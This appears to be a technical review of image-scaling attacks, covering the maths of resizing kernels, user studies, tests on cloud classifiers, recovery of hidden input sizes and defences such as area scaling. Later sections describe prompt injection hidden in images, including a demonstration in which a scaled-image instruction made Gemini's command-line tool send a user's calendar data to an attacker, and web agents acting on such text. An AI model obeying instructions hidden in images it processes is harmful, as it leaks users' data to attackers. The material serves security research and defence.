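| OpenCV bilinear | 4 | 4δ² | 16.1 dB |
| Area | 16 | 16δ² | 10.1 dB |

The attack needs a smaller change to the image with bicubic scaling than with bilinear scaling, even though bicubic scaling uses all sixteen pixels of each block and bilinear scaling uses only four. This is because most of the bicubic weight is near the centre of the block. The number of pixels a method uses is therefore an incomplete guide to its safety.

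Enlarging the source raises the PSNR under nearest-neighbour scaling but not under area scaling. Under nearest-neighbour scaling, ‖w‖² stays at 1 while β² grows, so the PSNR rises from 19.6 dB at β = 3 to 30 dB at β = 10. It passes 25 dB, the level that Quiring and colleagues treat as a strong match, at about β = 5.6. Under area scaling, ‖w‖² is 1/β², which cancels the β² factor, so the PSNR stays at 10.1 dB however large the source is.

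With OpenCV's bilinear method, the PSNR alternates between higher and lower values as the whole-number ratio β increases, because the method copies single pixels when β is odd. The PSNR is 19.6 dB at β = 3, 16.1 dB at β = 4 and 24.0 dB at β = 5. An attacker who enlarges the picture from a ratio of 4 to a ratio of 5 raises the PSNR by about 8 dB, of which the greater size alone would account for only 2 dB.

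In real pictures, the required change varies from pixel to pixel. The same formula applies if δ² is the average squared difference between T and the small picture that the unaltered source would produce.

### When kernels overlap

Because Pillow's wider kernels overlap, the attacker has to solve for all the output pixels in a row or column together. In the reduction from four pixels to two with weights of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, suppose the first output pixel must rise by 80 levels and the second must stay the same. The general formula gives changes to the four source pixels of about +98, +88, +2 and −31. The attacker darkens the last source pixel to cancel the effect of the brighter pixels on the second output pixel.

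The required change to the picture now depends on the pattern in the target. If both output pixels have to rise by δ, the sum of squared pixel changes is 1.96δ² for each output pixel. If one has to rise and the other to fall, it is 3.77δ² for each. OpenCV's bilinear method, which averages two separate pairs of pixels at this ratio, requires 2δ² in both cases. Overlap therefore means that fine detail in the target requires larger changes to the picture. In a large picture at β = 4, away from the borders, Pillow's bilinear method gives a PSNR of at most 10.1 dB for a typical change of 80 levels, the same value as for area scaling. The PSNR reaches that value only if every output pixel needs the same change.

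Some targets are impossible to reach. Suppose the attacker wants the two output pixels to be white (255) and black (0). The first is fully white only if source pixels 0, 1 and 2 are white, and the second is fully black only if source pixels 1, 2 and 3 are black. These requirements conflict at pixels 1 and 2. The closest the attacker can get is about 219 and 36, so no solution exists for a tolerance below 36 levels. Such conflicts may explain why Quiring and colleagues could not find a solution for every pair of pictures with Pillow's bilinear method.

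When kernels do not overlap and the weights are not negative, a solution always exists, because the attacker can fall back on direct writing. The pixel limits of 0 and 255 can still force a larger change to the image. For example, if two source pixels have a value of 180 and weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the target is 250, the smallest sum of squared changes would come from setting them to 208 and 264. Since the second pixel cannot exceed 255, the first has to rise to 235, which increases the sum of squared changes by about 10%.

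### Similar sizes

The attack needs a source image much larger than the classifier's input. Xiao and colleagues note that if the two sizes are close, resizing may discard too little information for the attack to work. The PSNR formula is consistent with this. For OpenCV's bilinear method at β = 2, β²‖w‖² equals 1, so the attacker does no better than against area scaling.

The early sheep pictures shrank threefold along only one axis, so one pixel in three had to carry the target. At δ = 80, that gives a PSNR of about 14.8 dB, but δ was presumably well below 80 because a sheep and a white wolf are both pale.

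A larger source image gives the attacker more free pixels, but Xiao and colleagues warned in 2017 that a very unusual size might make anyone who inspects the inputs suspicious.

### Dark targets in bright sources

The difference in brightness matters as much as size, because the squared error grows with δ². Xiao and colleagues describe the worst case as an entirely black target in an entirely white source. They say a solution is hard to find, and that even if the attacker found one, a person would notice dark dots across the white picture. A solution does exist for nearest-neighbour scaling, but the PSNR supports their warning about dots. With δ = 255, it is 12 dB at β = 4 and reaches 25 dB only when β is about 18. For a 224×224 classifier, reaching 25 dB would require a source roughly 4,000 pixels on each side, compared with about 1,250 for δ = 80.

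The attacker can reduce δ by choosing a source whose shrunken copy already resembles the target, or by using an edited copy of the source as the target. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, a no-left-turn sign in a 922×692 street picture becomes a turn-left sign when the picture is resized to 185×139. In another, a car in the corner of a 1280×720 picture disappears when the picture is resized to 384×215.

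Outside the edited area, δ is close to zero. If only 5% of the output pixels have to change, the mean squared error falls by a factor of 20 and the PSNR rises by 13 dB. The higher PSNR somewhat overstates how well the attack is hidden, because the changes within the edited area are as strong as before and a person may look straight at them.

Quiring and colleagues also tested targets that blend an unrelated picture into the shrunken source. An even blend halves δ and adds about 6 dB, but D shows a mixture of the two pictures, so the classifier may not give the label the attacker wants.

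### Rounding and other processing

Xiao and colleagues solve the problem with fractions, then convert the values to whole numbers after each stage because an 8-bit image file stores only whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes each source pixel by at most half a level, so it also changes a weighted average of those pixels by at most half a level, provided no weight is negative. If the conversion drops the fraction instead, each stage can darken an output pixel by almost one level. These errors can push D slightly outside a tolerance of 1 or 2.55 levels, but they are tiny compared with the difference between the cat and dog images. Requiring whole numbers from the start would turn the problem into an integer programme, which is generally much harder to solve.

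The calculation also assumes that the victim's software resizes A before doing anything else to it. If the software crops A first, the sampling positions usually shift, and the attacker has to know exactly which region remains. If it blurs or sharpens A first, it mixes the altered pixels with their neighbours. Xiao and colleagues expect the target to survive this filtering, though degraded, under nearest-neighbour scaling, but probably not under bilinear or bicubic scaling. If the attacker knows the earlier step and can invert it, Xiao and colleagues suggest applying the inverse to A in advance.

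## How often the attack works, and whether people notice

An attacker who knows the resizing method and the output size can compute an attack image for almost any pair of pictures, but an image that fools the classifier may still look wrong to a person. An experiment therefore has to check separately whether the classifier is fooled and whether people notice. In the tests described here, the researchers ran the resizing code themselves and knew its settings.

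Xiao and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in 2019. They wrote classification programs that used GoogLeNet in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and attacked them with a single pair of pictures, a 672×224 sheep and a 224×224 wolf. The attack succeeded for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. They produced no successful images for area scaling or for Lanczos scaling, which uses a wider kernel than bicubic, but warned readers not to consider those methods safe. The test showed that the attack is possible, but one pair is too few to measure how often it works.

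### The classifier's answer

Quiring and colleagues drew 600 source photographs at random from ImageNet. They paired each one with a random target image from a different category, and made sure that VGG19 also labelled the two differently. The sources fell into five bands of 120 by scaling ratio: 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 7.5 and 7.5 to 10. Where the horizontal and vertical ratios differed, the smaller one decided the band. The team attacked nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in three libraries: OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and TensorFlow 1.13.

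The attack reached the target class almost every time for eight of the nine combinations of library and method. Success meant a shared label among the top five. The rate for Pillow's bilinear method was 87%, because the solver found no solution for some pairs. Raising the tolerance for individual rows and columns contributed to the high rates.

All of these results come from one model, VGG19. Quiring and colleagues again used only this model in their 2023 study of detection methods, arguing that the architecture doesn't matter, and varied the scaling ratio instead. Their argument is strong when the output image D is almost identical to the target T, since any model would then label the two alike, but weaker when D is a rough copy, because some models classify noisy images more accurately than others.

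### What viewers noticed

To test the second condition, the Braunschweig group showed each of 36 people with different professional backgrounds three attack images per band of ratios. Participants identified what each image showed by choosing one or more of three categories: the source's, the target's and an unrelated one. The attack succeeded only if the person chose the source's category alone.

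With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attack images with a ratio above 5 passed this test. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, the participants identified the hidden target every time, even though attacks on the bicubic method almost always fooled the classifier.

PSNR followed the same trend, rising above 25 dB at high ratios for OpenCV and TensorFlow, as expected from the PSNR formula. For a 224×224 classifier, a ratio of 5 means a picture with 1,120 pixels on its shorter side. A phone photograph of 4,000×3,000 pixels has a ratio of more than 13, which is beyond the range tested, but a higher ratio favours the attacker.

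The design of the viewer study probably biased the result in both directions. The list of categories included the hidden object, so participants knew what to look for, unlike a casual viewer. But participants were asked about objects, not tampering, so someone who noticed odd speckles on the cat but could not make out a dog still counted as fooled. A suspicious moderator might have rejected the same file. The study was also too small to give a precise rate, because 36 people with three pictures each gave at most 108 answers for any one method and band.

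The 2023 study gives a rough idea of how often both conditions hold. The researchers made 1,000 new pairs from ImageNet with varying ratios and attacked seven vulnerable combinations: nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow. They kept only images that met both conditions, which left 585 for each combination, so the attack succeeded on both counts at least 58.5% of the time for every combination. They presumably judged likeness to the source by PSNR rather than by eye, since they had up to 7,000 images to sort.

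Whether a person notices the attack also depends on the size at which they see the picture. Lohn resized the altered sloth photograph, which turns into a shark at 299×299, to a range of other sizes. Copies somewhat larger than 299×299 contained few or no shark pixels, so a person viewing one would have seen a cleaner sloth than in the full-size file. Smaller copies contained enough shark pixels that a person might have become suspicious. Someone who knows to look for the regular grid of altered pixels can find it by zooming in on the full-size file.

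A viewer can see the target image when software shrinks the altered picture for display. Xiao and colleagues displayed their altered sheep picture at 224×224 in several web browsers from 2017 and 2018, and concluded that browser scaling can also change what a picture appears to show. A moderator who checks uploads as thumbnails might therefore see the wolf instead of the sheep.

### Two classifiers with different input sizes

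Lohn's own experiment tested what happens when a picture made for one classifier is given to another. It used 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. Each served once as the visible picture, resized to 2000×2000, and once as the hidden picture, at 299×299, but was never paired with itself. Lohn combined each pair by direct writing, which overwrites roughly 9% of the visible picture's pixels at this ratio of about 6.7.

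Lohn then classified the results with Inception V3, which takes 299×299 pixels, and VGG16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG19 that takes 224×224. Lohn resized the pictures with TensorFlow, first with its default settings and then with antialiasing. The table gives the top-1 accuracy for the visible and the hidden picture. For unaltered pictures, "hidden" refers to the label of the picture Lohn later embedded, so those values are the rate of matches by chance alone.

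| Pictures and resizing | Inception, visible | Inception, hidden | VGG, visible | VGG, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, default | 86.9% | 0.2% | 71.3% | 0.1% |
| Altered, default | 0.2% | 86.6% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Unaltered, antialiased | 85.0% | 0.2% | 69.0% | 0.1% |
| Altered, antialiased | 82.1% | 0.3% | 67.7% | 0.1% |

Inception recognised the hidden pictures as reliably as unaltered ones, and its top-5 accuracy was 97.5% for both. Its accuracy on the visible pictures fell to chance. The 86.9% for unaltered pictures is well above the 77.3% that PyTorch lists for its version of Inception V3, perhaps because Lohn's sample included photographs from the model's training set. That would not affect the comparison, because the same 1,000 pictures appear in every row.

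VGG almost never gave the hidden picture's label, because its resizing step reads a different grid of pixels from the one the attack changed. But its accuracy on the visible pictures fell by more than half, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.3%. The two grids overlap in places, so by the bilinear formula, about one in five of the pixels VGG received contained some of the hidden picture, scattered across the visible one like noise. An attacker who gets the output size wrong can't choose the label, but may still cause many errors.

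The attack works only if the image is shrunk to the exact size the attacker planned for. When Lohn shrank the sloth photograph to one pixel more or less than 299×299, pieces of the shark appeared only in the corners. A grid of 300 positions and a grid of 299 nearly match at both ends but differ by up to half a step in between, so they line up in both directions only near the corners. Because the size must be exact, an attacker can use one file to send different images to classifiers with different input sizes. In one version of the sloth photograph, Inception V3 would receive the shark and VGG16 the boat.

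With antialiasing, Inception's accuracy on the altered pictures returned to 82.1%, close to the 85.0% it achieved on unaltered pictures resized in the same way. Lohn attributes the remaining gap to traces of the hidden picture that the averaging blurs into the visible one. Antialiasing lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about two percentage points, and Lohn notes that it can be orders of magnitude slower for large pictures. The attack images in this test were made for the default resizing, so the result doesn't rule out an attack designed for resizing with antialiasing. Lohn expects such an attack would have to change the source picture extensively.

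The experiment did not include human viewers. If the hidden and visible pictures differ by 80 levels, which is typical, direct writing at this ratio gives a PSNR of about 21 dB. That is between the levels that Quiring and colleagues treat as a failure and as a strong match. Many of the 1,000 attack images may have looked slightly grainy.

### Cropping, blurring and other steps before the resize

In all these tests, the resizing code received the attack image exactly as the researchers computed it. Real software often changes a picture before resizing it. Xiao and colleagues discussed the likely effects of several such changes but did not measure them.

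Cropping before the resize usually breaks the attack because it shifts the sampling positions away from the altered pixels, much as happens at 300 pixels instead of 299. Xiao and colleagues think the target may still appear under nearest-neighbour scaling if the crop preserves the picture's proportions. Cropping after the resize, as in PyTorch's recipe for VGG19, only trims the edge of the target.

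They expected nearest-neighbour attacks to survive blurring better than bilinear ones, but simple arithmetic suggests that this depends on the filter. Suppose the software first replaces every pixel with the average of the 3×3 window centred on it, and the attacker has changed the sampled pixels by 80 levels. At a ratio of 4, a nearest-neighbour attack alters one isolated pixel per block. Averaging it with eight clean pixels reduces the change to about 9 levels. An attack on OpenCV's bilinear method alters four adjacent pixels per block. The window around each of them contains all four, so a change of about 36 levels remains. The bilinear attack therefore survives this filter better, though its target would be faint and it needed more visible changes to begin with.

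Rotating the attack image by an arbitrary angle probably destroys the target, because it tilts the grid of altered pixels and mixes them with their neighbours. Mirroring may do no harm, according to Xiao and colleagues, because some resizing methods give the same result in either direction. With OpenCV's bilinear method, for example, a mirrored attack image shrinks to a mirrored target. But the older TensorFlow formula starts at the first pixel, so at a ratio of 3 it reads pixels 0, 3 and 6 of a nine-pixel row. Mirroring moves the altered pixels to positions 8, 5 and 2, which the formula doesn't read, so the target disappears.

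Xiao and colleagues treat colour conversion as a kind of filtering. Ordinary greyscale conversion is milder than a blur because it replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its own red, green and blue values, without mixing in neighbouring pixels. The altered pixels stay where they are, and the classifier receives a greyscale version of the target.

JPEG compression, which is not on their list, should weaken the attack. The format saves space mainly by storing fine detail less accurately, and a grid of isolated altered pixels is very fine detail. Many JPEG files also store only one averaged colour value for each 2×2 block of pixels, so an isolated altered pixel would keep only about a quarter of its change in colour, though it might keep more of its change in brightness. The damage to the attack depends on the quality setting, and an attacker who can upload a lossless format such as PNG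 avoids it.

### Camera processing

*Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) tested whether the attack can survive the processing inside a camera. A camera sensor usually records only one colour at each location, and this unprocessed data is called RAW data. Software then estimates the other two colours from neighbouring locations, a step called demosaicing, before reducing noise and correcting colours. Each pixel of the finished photograph depends on several RAW values, so an attacker can't simply write the target into separate pixels.

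Li and Chen altered the RAW file so that the camera software itself would produce the attack image A. Instead of a fixed tolerance, they minimised a weighted sum of the two errors:

$$\frac{1}{mn}\lVert S-A\rVert_2^2 \;+\; c\,\frac{1}{m'n'}\lVert T-D\rVert_2^2$$

The first term measures how much A differs from the source, and the second measures how much the output image D differs from the target. The constant c sets their relative importance. The method starts from the original RAW file and improves it in small steps using the gradient, which shows how each RAW value affects the sum.

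One experiment used 86 RAW files from a Canon camera, five target images and two simple processing pipelines. One pipeline only performed demosaicing, and the other also applied a filter that smooths noise but preserves edges. With the parameter c set to 2.5 or 10, the classifier gave the output image the same label as the target every time. Smaller values of c altered the RAW files less but lowered the success rate. The classifier was a version of VGG16 trained on ten kinds of animal, so matching labels were easier to achieve than with ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

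Li and Chen measured likeness with a numerical loss and counted an attack as hidden if the loss was below 0.0250. At c = 2.5, the change to the RAW data stayed below this limit for four of the five targets in each pipeline. At c = 10, it exceeded the limit for all five. If the loss is the mean squared error of values scaled to between 0 and 1, as the formula suggests, 0.0250 corresponds to a PSNR of only 16 dB. The Braunschweig group treats anything below 15 dB as a failure, so the limit is lenient, and the perfect success rates are weak evidence of whether a viewer would notice the attack.

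More realistic camera software may include steps with no available gradient. For one such program, OpenISP, the two researchers trained a neural network to imitate its output and calculated the gradients from that network. All 100 RAW files they made this way were classified as the target after OpenISP processed them, under both nearest-neighbour and bicubic scaling. Bicubic scaling required larger changes for every target. The attack also succeeded every time in further tests on VGG19, ResNet and Inception V3, with 50 files each, which supports the argument that the model's architecture matters little once the resized picture matches the target.

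The attack requires access to the RAW file before the camera software processes it. Its success does not show that a printed attack image would work when held in front of a camera, where the printed pixels would rarely line up with those of the sensor. When Li and Chen replaced each RAW value with the average or median of the values around it, the success rate dropped to zero, although the classifier did not always recover the original category.

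### Newer models and methods

The Braunschweig experiment used library versions from 2019, and VGG19 was already old then. Recent studies have used a different method or kind of model instead of repeating the experiment with current classifiers and libraries.

In *Resolution Attack*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, to create pictures that show one thing at 512×512 pixels and another at 64×64. One description, such as "a photo of a dog", guides the broad shapes, and another, such as one of a lion, guides the fine detail. Shrinking the picture removes the detail and leaves the dog. The method does not depend on skipped pixels, and antialiasing would probably not prevent it, because averaging pixels preserves broad shapes.

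Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a classifier labelled the full-size picture correctly and gave the small one the label of the hidden object. Across ResNet-50, VGG19, Inception V3, EfficientNet and DenseNet, success rates ranged from about 43% (Inception V3) to 77%. These rates are well below the near-perfect rates of the pixel-sampling attack, but the two sets are not directly comparable, because this experiment also required a correct label for the large picture, and the hidden object appeared only after a separate reduction to 64×64. That is far below the classifiers' input sizes, which ranged from 224×224 to 384×384.

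Other researchers have studied attacks on vision-language models, where the hidden content is often an instruction to the model. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87% to 91% for such attacks. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) also uses sizes of 512×512 and 64×64. It counts an attack as successful if a model's description of the large picture leaves out the hidden content and its description of the small one includes it. A model therefore takes the place of the human viewer, and the paper explicitly does not claim that people would fail to notice the content.

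## Attacks on services whose resizing settings are hidden

Quiring and colleagues ran the resizing code themselves when they attacked VGG19. An outsider attacking a commercial service sees only its answers, such as a list of labels or a written description, and has to work out what size the service shrinks each picture to and which resizing method and library it uses.

Keeping the resizing settings secret does little to protect a classifier. An error of a single pixel in the output size can ruin the attack, but there are few plausible settings for an attacker to try.

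### The size of the search

Image-scaling attacks are sensitive to wrong resizing settings, so an attacker can use one to test a guess about a service's settings. The attacker submits a picture whose hidden object appears only under the guessed settings. If the service names that object, the guess is probably right.

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues observed that most common image classifiers took square pictures with sides of 201 to 300 pixels, and that popular frameworks shrank pictures by nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic scaling. Counting each method once for OpenCV and once for Pillow gives six candidates, or 600 combinations with the 100 possible sizes. One test picture could cover four combinations, so the whole search took at most 150 queries and a few minutes.

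Adding more sizes to the list would make little difference. With 1,000 candidate sizes, the same search would take 1,500 queries. An unusual step before the resize, such as a crop by an unknown rule, would be a greater obstacle because the search would have to cover that step too.

### The 2019 tests on cloud services

Xiao and colleagues ran this search on four commercial image-recognition services: Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba's Aliyun. They then used the settings they had inferred for each service to hide a wolf in a picture, which they sent to that service.

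| Service | Inferred size | Inferred method | Answer to the picture that hid a wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 227×227 | OpenCV bilinear | "wolf", 0.98 |
| Baidu | 256×256 | OpenCV bicubic | "Grey Wolf", 0.94 |
| Aliyun | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear | "Grey Wolf", 49%; "White Wolf", 30% |
| Tencent | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear | "Grey Wolf", 88% |

The inferred sizes are plausible. GoogLeNet takes 224×224 pixels, and AlexNet takes 227×227. None of the nine models the team listed takes 256×256, but PyTorch's preprocessing for VGG19 resizes pictures to 256 before cropping them, and Baidu's software may have done something similar. The main evidence for all these sizes is that attacks based on them worked.

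For a larger test, the team collected 935 pictures from the internet in 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals. They cropped each picture to 800×600 pixels and hid the same small picture of a sheep in it. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for all 935. Azure returned tags and a written description instead of a ranking, and tagged more than 60% of the pictures as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

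Every picture hid the same sheep, so the test is better evidence about the inferred settings than about the range of objects an attacker can hide. If the settings were right, each classifier received almost the same sheep image 935 times and should have given nearly identical scores. Azure's less consistent answers suggest that its processing differed somewhat from the inferred settings.

The test also didn't measure whether a person would have noticed the sheep. Shrinking an 800×600 image to 224×224 pixels gives ratios of about 3.6 and 2.7, and shrinking it to Baidu's 256×256 gives lower ones. All of these are below 5, the ratio above which most attack images deceived the Braunschweig group's viewers.

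Xiao and colleagues reported the problem to all four companies before publication. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on a fix when the paper appeared. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing solutions with the team. The results describe the services as they were in 2019, although Gao and colleagues later ran a related test on Tencent's service.

### Hidden instructions to vision-language models

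A vision-language model can read text in a picture, so an attacker can hide a written instruction instead of an object. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that a model processes, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction from the user. What the model does in response matters more than a wrong label, especially if the model can send e-mail or open files.

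Many newer models accept pictures of different sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how its researchers hid instructions in pictures and got them to the model in several products that shrink uploads: Google's Gemini command-line program, the Gemini website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI assistant.

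The researchers had to identify the resizing method and library each product used. They submitted test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, that different methods distort differently. The distortions usually revealed the method, so the researchers did not need to try every combination.

In the main demonstration, a user gave the Gemini command-line program a harmless-looking picture containing an instruction that became visible only after the picture was scaled. The instruction led the model to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's e-mail address. The program could do this because it was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and was configured to approve every action without asking the user.

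Users were also unlikely to notice the instruction. The command-line program showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio displayed the large picture, not the small one the model received. Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, show users the picture as the model receives it, and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. Confirmation would also limit the harm from instructions hidden in other ways.

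Trail of Bits published no success rates. Its demonstrations show that the attack can work on these products, but not how often it works or how many products share the weakness.

### Recovering the settings of newer models

*Steal the Patch Size*, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, describes another way to recover hidden image sizes. A vision-language model usually cuts its input into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, showed models a grid of coloured cells and asked how many cells were along each side. When the cell borders line up with the patch borders, each patch contains a single flat colour and no edge. The model then tends to miscount the cells, although a person can see the grid clearly.

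As the researchers varied the size of the cells, accuracy fell at regular intervals, and the spacing of these drops revealed the patch size. They checked the method on open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose settings are public. They then applied it to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Inferred patch size | Inferred input size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16×16 | 512×512 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16×16 | Depends on the picture |
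| Claude 3.7 | 14×14 | Depends on the picture |
| Claude 4.5 | 14×14 | Depends on the picture |

For GPT-4o, the drops in accuracy showed only that the input was 32 patches wide. This fits both 512 pixels with 16-pixel patches and 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches. To choose between the candidates, the researchers resized pictures to four different sizes before giving them to the model. Resizing to 512 pixels changed its answers clearly less than resizing to any of the other three sizes.

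A full series of measurements took about 48,000 queries, compared with 150 in 2019. The pattern was already visible with a sixth as many, which cost roughly $10 to $50, an amount most attackers could afford. The companies have since released newer models whose settings may differ.

The technique finds the input size but not the interpolation method, which an image-scaling attacker also needs. But once the size is known, few combinations remain. With the six interpolation methods considered in 2019, for example, there would be six instead of 600. For the models whose input size depends on the picture, there may be no downscaling to exploit unless the picture exceeds some limit.

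Knowing a service's hidden resizing settings also helps attackers who don't rely on skipped pixels. The Carnegie Mellon team used the settings it recovered to design adversarial perturbations rather than image-scaling attacks. On 1,000 pictures, perturbations designed for GPT-4o's resizing made the model name the attacker's chosen class 86.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for perturbations designed without that knowledge. The success rate of the same pictures on Claude 3.7 fell from 13.5% to 4.5% because the team had also designed them to fail there.

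### Searching with the model's answers

*Chameleon*, from December 2025, skips the separate inference step. Its program alters a picture, submits it to the model and uses the answer to decide what to change next. The tests used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 20 pictures. Two search strategies, with 100 attempts each, succeeded 87% and 91% of the time.

These rates are weak evidence that the attack exploited image scaling. Success ranged only from 86% to 92% across nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, and the altered pictures reportedly transferred well between methods. An attack that relied on skipped pixels should depend strongly on the scaling method. The program may instead have found changes that affect the model directly, as ordinary adversarial perturbations do.

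The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives a success rate of 84.5% instead of 87% or 91%. For comparison, it gives 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt, which doesn't appear in the results. The researchers call the changes imperceptible, but the average distances they report correspond to a PSNR of about 21 to 23 dB. The largest distance corresponds to about 13 dB, which the Braunschweig group would count as a failed attack.

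### Text that becomes legible only when small

The 2019 attacks and the methods Trail of Bits describes set the pixels that most affect the resized image to chosen values. An attacker can also hide text as a broad shape under fine texture, the way the *Resolution Attack* experiment hid dogs in pictures of lions.

Suppose a picture of leaves contains a letter that is on average 30 levels darker than the leaves around it, and the brightness of the picture varies with a standard deviation of 60 levels. At full size, the difference is half the standard deviation, so the letter is hard to see. Area scaling by a factor of eight averages 64 pixels at a time. If the pixels vary independently, the standard deviation falls to 60/√64 = 7.5 levels, while the letter remains 30 levels darker. The difference is now four times the standard deviation, and the letter stands out. Neighbouring pixels in a real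 photograph are correlated, so the variation would fall less, but the letter would still become easier to see.

Antialiasing therefore stops the attacks that exploit skipped pixels but not this kind.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (November 2026) tested the idea with written instructions. The researchers, most of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, used an image generator to work text into textured scenes such as foliage and woven fabric. They trained the generator on examples in which a separate model could read the text at 64×64 pixels but not at 512×512. They made 300 test pictures from 30 instructions and 10 scenes, and did not change them after seeing the target models' outputs.

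At 64×64, four commercial models reported the hidden text in the small copy but not in the full-size picture in an average of 58.75% of cases, ranging from 54% for Gemini 3 Flash to 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The best existing generator in the comparison reached 41%. The researchers shrank the pictures themselves, so they did not need to know how each service resized its uploads.

The average fell sharply when they shrank the same pictures less:

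| Size of the small copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64×64 | 58.75% |
| 128×128 | 17.68% |
| 224×224 | 6.85% |
| 336×336 | 5.60% |

This makes the attack less of a threat to the services in the earlier experiments. The Carnegie Mellon team inferred an input size of 512×512 for GPT-4o, and a 512×512 picture wouldn't shrink at that size. The attack is better suited to software that passes thumbnails to a model than to software that resizes pictures to a typical input size. The study did not test larger originals, so it doesn't show whether a 4,096×4,096 picture could hide text that appears when the picture is shrunk to 512×512.

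A separate experiment with 100 pictures supports the distinction between the two kinds of attack. The researchers counted how often an open model from the Qwen family read the text only after the reduction to 64×64. The rate was 68% with their usual method, Lanczos scaling, and 67% with area scaling as a defence, even though area scaling is one of the hardest targets for an attack on skipped pixels.

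### From reading an instruction to following it

The same study tested web agents, programs that use a model to operate websites. Each agent visited a page that contained ordinary controls, controls the researchers had planted, and one of the pictures with hidden text. The researchers recorded whether the agent reported the hidden instruction and whether it took an action that served the attacker.

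| Agent's model | Reported the instruction, baseline | Reported the instruction, attack | Took a harmful action, baseline | Took a harmful action, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3% | 67.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 30.3% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The attack made both agents much more likely to notice the instruction, but they rarely acted on it. If each percentage covers all 300 test cases, harmful actions rose from 7 in the baseline to 12 under attack with Gemini 3 Flash, and from 5 to 11 with GPT-4o. These differences could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the experiment does not demonstrate reliable control of an agent.

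The Trail of Bits demonstration had a more serious outcome than the web-agent test, but the two results are compatible. Trail of Bits showed what can happen when a model follows a hidden instruction and the software lets it act without confirmation. The web-agent test measured how often agents acted on such instructions in one artificial setting. Neither measured how often this happens to ordinary users of commercial products.

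### Reports of real attacks

In August 2020, Rieck said in the TU Braunschweig press release that nobody had reported an actual attack. The later studies and demonstrations described here, up to November 2026, are all by researchers, and none documents malicious use. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, a news report on the Trail of Bits work, describes a demonstration and mentions no victims.

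The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A company that finds a wrong label will probably blame the classifier, because classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary pictures. To discover the attack, someone would have to examine the original file closely or reproduce the small copy that the model received.

An attacker might want to get forbidden pictures past an automatic content filter, one of the uses that Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2019. The attacker would hide a harmless picture in the forbidden one, so that the classifier receives the harmless picture after resizing. Concealment would matter less than in the cat-to-dog example, because the intended viewers only need to recognise the forbidden picture and may not care about speckles.

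Xiao and colleagues also imagined a scanned contract that shows different text in different browsers, and an advertisement for illegal drugs that appears only on a particular phone. They acknowledged that a web page could target the advertisement more simply with a script that checks the visitor's browser. Easier methods like this may be one reason criminals have had little need for image scaling. However, the attack now requires less technical skill, because Trail of Bits has released free software that makes such pictures.

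## Resizing methods and filters that prevent the attack

A developer can stop an attack that relies on skipped pixels without changing the classifier. They can either switch to a resizing method that uses every pixel, or keep the vulnerable method and repair the pixels it will use before resizing the picture.

### What a safe method has to do

Quiring and colleagues set out two requirements for an ideal method. It has to read every source pixel at least once, which means that the kernel must be at least as wide as the distance between sampling positions:

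$$\sigma \ge \beta$$

To prevent the attack, a resizing method has to read every pixel in the picture and give all the pixels in the kernel the same weight. At β = 4, OpenCV's bicubic kernel reads every pixel but weights them unequally, so an attacker still faces the equivalent of only about two source pixels per output pixel.

Equal weights are best because moving one output pixel by δ levels costs at least δ²/‖w‖² in squared changes. If k source pixels contribute and their weights add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

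$$1 = \Big(\sum_u w_u\Big)^2 \le k\sum_u w_u^2 = k\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The smallest sum of squared pixel changes the attacker needs is therefore kδ² if every weight is 1/k, and less if the weights are uneven.

BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where Rieck is a fellow, says scaling attacks are possible wherever software downscales images, video or audio without a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies and keeps low ones.

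Area scaling meets both requirements in all three libraries that Quiring and colleagues inspected.

Pillow's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods more than meet the first requirement. Their kernels are 2β, 4β and 6β wide, so each source pixel away from the border falls within two, four or six windows along each axis. The weights are uneven, but the windows are so large that no pixel dominates. At β = 4, the heaviest pixel has about 4.8% of the weight in Pillow's bilinear method and 5.8% in its bicubic method, compared with 6.25% for every pixel in area scaling.

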